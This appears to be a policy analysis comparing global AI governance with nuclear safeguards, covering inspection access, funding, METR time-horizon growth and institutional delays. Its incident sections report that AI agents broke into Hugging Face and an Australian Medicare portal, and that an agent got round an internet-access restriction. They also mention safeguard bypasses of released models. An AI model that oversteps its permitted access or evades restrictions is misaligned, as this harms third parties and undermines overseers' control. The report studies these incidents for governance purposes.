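Britain's AISI can examine frontier models before their release, but only because developers let it. The Council of Europe convention will bind its parties once it comes into force, but it gives no foreign inspector the right to examine a model. Unlike the nuclear system, none of the AI arrangements in the table has both legal force and access.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the nuclear arrangement, though it is not in the table because it is a regional law. EU regulators can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. But the United States never agreed to the Act, so the regulators' power over American companies depends on those companies wanting to sell in Europe.

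Private power companies have admitted IAEA inspectors for decades, which suggests that companies can be willing to admit testers who have the power to punish them.

A well-organised body may still have no right to inspect. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI instruments and institutions from 0 to 5 on their formal structure, such as a founding charter, permanent staff and voting rules. The Council of Europe convention scored four although it was not in force, as did the OECD's AI principles, which are not binding. The UN bodies and the Hiroshima process scored three, Bletchley two, and WAICO, whose founders had not yet signed their agreement, one. The IAEA would score five, but its inspectors' right of entry comes from the safeguards agreements, which this scale does not measure.

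### Who answers for a company

The NPT places obligations on states, so if a private plant in Japan cannot account for its plutonium, the IAEA takes the matter up with the Japanese government. The most specific AI promises, in the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code, apply to companies. When xAI removed the thresholds from its safety framework, no government therefore had to explain the change to another government.

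The Council of Europe convention and the US-China channel are exceptions. The convention makes governments responsible for having measures that cover private companies, though these measures may be voluntary. The channel runs between governments, which would presumably have to report incidents that their companies caused.

Outside checks of AI companies have had some effect. OpenAI said it had repaired GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke through them, but the company chose how to respond. Governments have been under even less pressure. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) noted that fewer than a quarter of the countries behind UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools, and that the others faced no repercussions.

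The nuclear system can also fail at the last step, as it did when the Security Council received the Iranian case in September 2026 and imposed no new measures. But the IAEA's Board had at least formally found Iran in breach. None of the AI arrangements gives anyone the job of deciding whether a party has broken its promise, so when British lawmakers and Google disagreed about whether the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was a breach, nobody had the authority to settle it.

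### Forums without the United States or China

| | China takes part | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States takes part** | Bletchley, the 2023 Hague call, the New Delhi declaration, the US-China channel | The Hiroshima code, the institutes' network, the 2024 Seoul texts, the Council of Europe convention (signed, not ratified), the declaration on military AI |
| **The United States stays out or objects** | The UN panel and Dialogue, WAICO, the 2025 Paris summit statement | The 2026 text on military AI from A Coruña, the Paris Call, the Norway–Finland call at its launch |

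The four arrangements that include both the United States and China impose no binding duties and provide for no outside checks. The institutes that test unreleased models belong to a network that does not include China.

Guey and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They scored how strongly each text stresses various principles, then subtracted the scores for rights and safety from those for sovereignty, development and openness. WAICO's proposed design scored +2, the UN bodies 0, Bletchley −1, and the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe convention −1.5. Bodies that admit only countries with shared values tended to stress rights and safety, while those open to every state gave more weight to development.

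The researchers chose a small sample to represent four blocs, so some of the contrast comes from the selection. Their scale runs from −2 to +3, which makes zero a poor midpoint. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored WAICO on what its founder said it would be. The Bletchley Declaration also fits the theory poorly, because China signed it even though it was mostly about safety.

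The division was still growing in summer 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held on 23 July. Two months later the two governments agreed on their incident channel, so they can cooperate in private while disagreeing more in larger forums.

### Money and staff

The IAEA spends more than a third of its budget of just over €400 million on safeguards, which comes to at least €700,000 for each of the 190 states it covers. AISI has about £66 million a year. If it spent half of that on five developers, it would have £6.6 million for each. By this rough measure AISI is well funded, but the comparison overstates how far its money goes, because AISI has to keep building harder tests while nuclear inspectors can keep using the same units and many of the same instruments.

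The American institute started with up to $10 million for 2024. The known figures for the UN panel and the OECD's reporting work are mostly about people and output rather than money. The panel has 40 members, and OECD staff had 60 company reports to check by November 2026.

*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) says there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution at the UN's 2024 summit, where governments agreed to create the panel. Chesterman had been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body, so he knew what it had hoped for. But more money would not close the main gap with the IAEA, because a panel with ten times the staff would still need OpenAI's permission to see one of its models.

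### What was different in the 1950s

When the IAEA began work in 1957, governments controlled the important materials. Until 1964, American law made the federal government the owner of all the bomb material in the country. Only a few countries could supply reactors or enriched fuel, so they could insist on inspections in return for reactors and fuel, and stop the fuel if a buyer broke the terms.

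Suppliers did not always use this power well. In the 1950s Canada provided India with a research reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use, but did not require inspections. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. The main suppliers then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for exports.

In 2023 the frontier models belonged to private companies, and governments began by asking them for access. Chesterman points out that a few companies still decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, but he adds that states keep great power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. The American order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 supports his point about state power. Private ownership therefore helps explain why governments started with requests, but not why they have mostly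 kept to requests since.

The IAEA's founders were also rivals, so rivalry between the leading powers explains less of the difference than one might expect. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, finds this hopeful. He argues that an agreement between Washington and Moscow looked politically impossible in 1953, and that four years later they had an agency because both preferred "mutual visibility" to "mutual opacity".

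The IAEA mostly inspected other countries and did not give the United States and the Soviet Union a view of each other's weapons programmes. The NPT later let both keep their bombs. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Those two governments would be accepting inspections of the kind that the United States and the Soviet Union had mainly arranged for other countries.

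The danger was also easier to agree on in the 1950s, because nobody had to argue about whether an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Chesterman thinks major changes in international institutions require a crisis, and he traces the IAEA back to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the agency opened twelve years after those bombings, and the Baruch Plan for international control had failed in between, so shared fear was not enough, though it may have been necessary.

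With AI, governments often agree on words but mean different things by them. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness, which every G20 member supports as a principle. In the EU it has led to bans on some uses of facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, permits software that recognises people's ethnicity. Governments also disagreed about which dangers to put first, with Britain giving more weight to long-term safety and the EU to harms already happening.

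### What AI could offer as a reward

The reward for accepting nuclear inspections persuaded countries that lacked nuclear technology. Most of the rewards available for AI would also appeal to countries that lack the technology, which is a problem because the models to inspect are in the United States and China, which already have it.

Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear supplies. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal called "Chips for Peace", after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries outside the group. Chips give a supplier some lasting influence, since a developer needs new ones to stay at the frontier. But chips already delivered keep working after the supplier cuts off the buyer, while a reactor runs out of fuel.

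China has a strong reason to want American chips, but the United States still intends to restrict their sale. Other countries can't easily use chips to put pressure on the United States, because American companies design them. The American chip industry depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American military support and would be unlikely to risk it over AI inspections.

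Access to the best models is already valuable enough to cause diplomatic friction. Accascina writes that in the summer of 2026 Washington let about a hundred American institutions use Anthropic's most capable model, and that European officials complained of depending on American decisions. Access would be an easy reward to withdraw, because a company can cut off a model on its own servers within minutes. It would also lose value quickly, because Chinese models with public weights have been only months behind on cyber tasks.

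Other countries could influence American companies directly by attaching conditions to sales in their markets, since the companies want foreign customers. The EU already does this, and the prime minister of Barbados wants to do it too. But these countries would have to be willing to go without a popular product if its developer refused the conditions.

Accascina suggests a good reputation as a reward that would be easier to provide. Developers already cite British and American tests as evidence that they are responsible, and he thinks they would also want the trust of the other 191 UN members. He proposes a small UN testing unit, and companies would extend their existing voluntary agreements to it. This might attract developers that expect to pass the tests, but it gives others little reason to take part.

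### One central body or many

Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge a "regime complex". *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) observes that AI governance now resembles one. Scholars disagree about whether governments should improve this arrangement or replace it with a central body.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp set out much of the debate before ChatGPT existed, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised* (2020). They concluded from the history of trade, environmental and other agreements that a well-designed central body could help, but that a badly designed one might be worse than having many separate bodies.

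Supporters of governing AI through many bodies start from the variety of problems it raises. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a weapons agreement and a training programme for poor countries need different members, and that governments can begin work on some subjects without waiting for a treaty. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) compares AI governance to the internet, which keeps working when one connection fails because data can take another route.

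The comparison holds for tasks that several bodies perform. Many organisations publish AI principles, so losing one would do little harm. But Britain and the United States do most of the government testing of unreleased frontier models, and neither the UN nor the OECD could take over if developers stopped cooperating with those two countries. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust* also favours a network, but it says that guidance is outpacing implementation and calls for the state institutes to become part of a shared public infrastructure.

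When many bodies divide the work, they can also leave gaps or work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases and so became a problem for climate negotiators. Governments took almost thirty years to agree on a correction. The AI initiatives could conflict in a similar way, since developers following the Hiroshima code are supposed to protect their models' weights, while WAICO is meant to promote open-source AI. Military uses are one gap, because neither the UN panel nor the Council of Europe convention covers them.

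A central body could cover such gaps and spare small countries the cost of sending experts to a dozen meetings. A July 2026 post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog proposed giving an organisation called WAICO a treaty-based power to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The WAICO that countries founded that month has no known power of this kind.

Roberts and colleagues doubted that states would ever grant a central AI body the powers it needed, including access to private companies' work. They also thought the chance of founding several new institutions through a strong democratic procedure was slim. Governments have since created the UN panel and WAICO, so founding an institution was easier than they expected, but neither body has access to private companies' work.

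Cihon and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between breadth and depth. Agreements rarely attract many countries while also placing heavy demands on them. The NPT did both, with 191 parties and compulsory inspections, partly because it exempted the five countries that already had nuclear weapons from those inspections. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China would leave out most frontier AI development.

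Both sides worry that companies will capture the regulator. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, and Roberts and colleagues think an AI agency would be more vulnerable than the IAEA because so much money is at stake. But when governance is spread across many forums, large companies have an advantage over small campaign groups because they can afford to send people to all of them. Kerry and colleagues want regulators to work closely with industry. Brookings, which published their article, takes donations from some of the largest AI companies, so readers may want to check whether others give the same advice.

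The last dispute is over "forum shopping", in which a government or company takes an issue to whichever body suits it. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries moved talks on intellectual property out of a UN trade body and eventually into the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. But weaker parties can do it too, as they did with the 1997 landmine treaty.

AI developers already choose among the available codes. Meta accepted the Seoul commitments, refused to sign the EU's code of practice and has filed no Hiroshima report. Companies may also choose among countries, and the United Nations University warns that fragmented regulation encourages them to look for countries with easier rules. A central body would reduce this choice only if the countries that host the companies joined it.

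Chesterman therefore thinks that the design of institutions cannot be separated from who holds power. Reviewing a 600-page book on AI governance by Matthijs Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors, he found that it used the word "we" more than 400 times. But states and companies have different powers and may have little reason to use them for a common purpose. Cihon and colleagues had similarly conceded in 2020 that the real problem might be geopolitical.

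The nuclear system also consists of several bodies rather than one. The IAEA inspects, the Security Council can impose sanctions, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates export rules. But these bodies are connected, since the IAEA has to report non-compliance to the Council. If AISI concluded that an unreleased model was too dangerous, no agreement would oblige it to tell any international body, and no such body would have to act.

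## Whether the arrangements can keep pace

The UN published the first report of its scientific panel 33 months after appointing an advisory body on AI. Whether that is too slow depends on how much the models changed in the meantime. The research group METR measures this change by the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

### How fast the models improve

To find a model's time horizon, METR gives it a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The time horizon is usually the length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a model that solves nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the five-hour tasks and hardly any two-week tasks has a horizon of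 five hours. That is how long the tasks take a person, and the model may need much less time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent estimates are closer to four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November 2026 update found a doubling every 3.6 months. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

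METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because its January 2026 test set had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and when a model solves most of the long ones, too few failures remain to show where its success rate falls to 50%. In March, METR (2026) added that errors in the human completion times probably inflate the best models' horizons. Correcting them might lower these horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

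In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Models were weaker at the tasks requiring judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

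The pace of AI progress may be increasing. METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

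### Institutional delays measured in doublings

The time horizon grows during a delay by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. If it doubles every four months, for example, it doubles 8.25 times in 33 months and grows by a factor of about 300 (2⁸·²⁵).

| Delay | Months | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
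| From the Bletchley summit to AISI's first tests before release | 3 | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| From the Chernobyl accident to the convention on early notification | 5 | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| From the Hiroshima code to the OECD's questionnaire for companies | 15 | 13-fold | 4-fold |
| From the signing of the Council of Europe treaty to December 2026, when it was still not in force | 27 | 110-fold | 14-fold |
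| From the UN advisory body to the panel's first report | 33 | 300-fold | 26-fold |
| From Eisenhower's speech to the IAEA Statute's entry into force | 43 | 1,700-fold | 71-fold |

If models could do one-hour tasks when the UN appointed its advisory body, then by the time of the panel's report 33 months later they could do 26-hour tasks on the slow trend, or 300-hour tasks on the fast one. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, rather than every four as in the fast trend, it would grow about 570-fold over the same period.

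The record is closer to the fast trend. In January METR put the horizon of GPT-4, the leading model of October 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Growth from there to a 40-hour work week in November 2026 is almost 700-fold in 37 months, or a doubling about every four months. METR used different tasks for the two figures, so this is only a rough check.

### Longer tasks and greater danger

A 300-fold longer horizon does not make a model 300 times as dangerous. Some dangers may appear suddenly, when a model becomes able to do the one step an attacker could not, and others may hardly depend on task length. The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. In another note, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world.

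Even in AI research, everyday work is harder for models than the tests are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from inside the companies to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The test-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer.

The company's own data partly support him. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves through these figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, show agents succeeding half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. But on the same curves the agents became hardly more reliable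 at short tasks, since the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

The curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside them, though the October value agrees with Naam's. Slow progress in reliability is only partly reassuring, because while a company that wants to replace its researchers needs reliable agents, an attacker who can try many times without being noticed may be content with 50%.

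The growth figures also do not show that every delay does harm. In November 1955, between Eisenhower's speech and the start of the IAEA, the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb far more powerful than its first atomic bomb. This did not make the safeguards obsolete, because a bomb-maker still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. A rule about AI becomes outdated quickly if it depends on what models can do, as a compute threshold does. But a duty to tell a government that an AI agent has broken into its computers would have been as clear in 2023 as in 2026.

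### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Detailed reports did not become public until 26 August.

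None of the 2023 arrangements required OpenAI to report the attack to a foreign government or an international body. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so even a duty to warn other countries would have applied only if the attack had put people abroad at risk. It might have, since developers all over the world keep their models on Hugging Face.

The two companies dealt with the attack themselves. The UN panel's brief and the Security Council's meeting came in September, much too late to stop the attack, though both bodies could still learn from it.

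### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident took longer to become public. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending in Australia. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data, including non-public files. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

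Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past agent runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can send security tips. | 83 |
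| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, see the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal. | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told. | 92 |

In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but the released documents date it a month earlier. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government and called the way it did so unacceptable. OpenAI said the gap after August was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia was also slow, since the news took nine days to get from a mailbox to the prime minister's office.

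Australia had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the 2023 statement on testing, and its institute belongs to the international network, but none of this entitled it to a warning. If the five-day limit in the EU's code of practice had applied from 12 August, Australia would have known about the breach by 17 August, 24 days before the email. The limit would not have shortened the first 54 days, because neither OpenAI nor the Australian security agencies had noticed the breach.

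Australia also responded at the national level. It closed the portal, moved the data to safer systems and set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Two models offline for 18 days

The US government acted much faster when it suspected a danger in a released model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. Experts at Amazon then warned the government that users could get round Fable's safeguards and use the model to find weaknesses in software, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil Fable a Mythos*.

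The order that led Anthropic to take both models offline arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and covered even the company's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

Foreign governments had no say. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost the model along with everyone else. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, responded by stressing technological sovereignty and citing £1.1 billion of British investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). No agreement required the United States to warn its allies or show them its evidence, although a real danger would have concerned them too.

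The evidence was also disputed. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. The company later admitted that in one case Fable had written code showing how someone might exploit a weakness, but said that several less capable models could do the same. Those models stayed online. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and no international body could check it against the government's.

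In response to the order, Anthropic added safeguards that it says block 99% of such attempts, and agreed to give the US government priority access to future models with implications for national security. A state with legal power over a developer can therefore intervene within days, but it decides alone which risks justify intervening and which foreigners lose access.

### How fast governments moved after Chernobyl

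The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the IAEA, and it came into force a month later. It requires prompt warning of an accident, including its time, place and nature.

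The notification convention is the best evidence that states can agree on binding duties quickly after a shock, even during the Cold War. It took five months, a little over one doubling of the time horizon on the fast trend. But the IAEA already had staff and a meeting hall, and in 1985 it had published guidelines on sharing information about accidents. The duty was also easy to accept, since notifying neighbouring countries of an accident does not require a country to change its reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with how countries run their power stations, followed only in 1994.

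By early December 2026, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, governments had adopted nothing comparable for AI. The signatories of the Paris Call had promised to share information about serious incidents, and the hosts in Bridgetown wanted a voluntary framework within a year. The attack killed nobody, so it probably frightened governments less than Chernobyl, which killed people and spread radiation across Europe.

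A similar convention for AI would also need domestic laws requiring developers to report incidents to their governments. In the Medicare case, the United States would have had to notify Australia, but it could have done so only if OpenAI had told Washington first. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, whereas the Australian government learned of the breach only because the developer reported it. A duty to notify might therefore be even more useful for AI than for reactors, but it would depend more on private companies noticing incidents and reporting them honestly.

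### Rules that leave the details for later

One reply to pessimists is that a treaty can set a goal and let a smaller body update the technical details. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a large majority vote, which binds every party without a new ratification. In 1990 they used this power to set a 2000 deadline for ending the main ozone-destroying gases, and in 1992 they moved it up to 1996. An AI treaty could similarly require developers to test for dangerous abilities and let a committee revise the tests every few months.

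The parties to the Montreal Protocol knew which gases to measure but still needed a formal amendment to add a new one. An AI committee would often have to change what it measures, and it would need access to the newest models to know when. It would also have power over American and Chinese companies, so it is hard to imagine the Trump administration accepting its majority votes. If governments agree only on the goal, they may end up with something like the Hiroshima code, which leaves each company to decide what is "appropriate".

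Rules about reporting may suit this approach better than limits on models. OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to track and publish how much AI is speeding up their own research. A law could impose that duty now and let a regulator choose the measures. The regulator would still need to keep the same method for some time, because progress is hard to follow when a company changes its method. OpenAI revised its method between its September and November reports.

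### Testers who started within months

AISI's early start shows that public bodies are not always slow. Outside testers have since gained more access in some places. Anthropic, for example, has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Testers can fall behind even after a quick start. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range sooner than the institute had predicted. METR's work at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, long enough for the time horizon to grow by about half on the fast trend. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted much of the evidence. The company said this information was confidential and could speed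 up other developers. That reason is plausible, since publishing a faster way to build frontier models could make the problem worse. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR, and Mother Jones notes that METR's access still depends on company policy.

### Slowing the developers

Governments would have more time if developers slowed down, and in 2026 some did so for short periods. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider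 pause for its most capable models and then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, companies coordinate the pace of progress, and governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that step. A year earlier, few people would have expected the heads of two leading developers to support a slower pace in public.

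Both companies committed to admitting evaluators, but not to a particular speed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had a reason to look responsible, though investors might equally have preferred a company that promised to go faster. Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Trump said the United States would not slow down. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

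The pauses were also short compared with government delays. If all progress had stopped for two weeks, a horizon that doubles every four months would have been about 8% lower than without the pause. The UN panel would have needed a pause of almost three years to publish its first report before the models changed. A pause of a few months would be more useful to a testing institute, which could finish examining a model before its developer trained the next one. But the developers chose when to pause, and no government or international body had a say in when they could start again.
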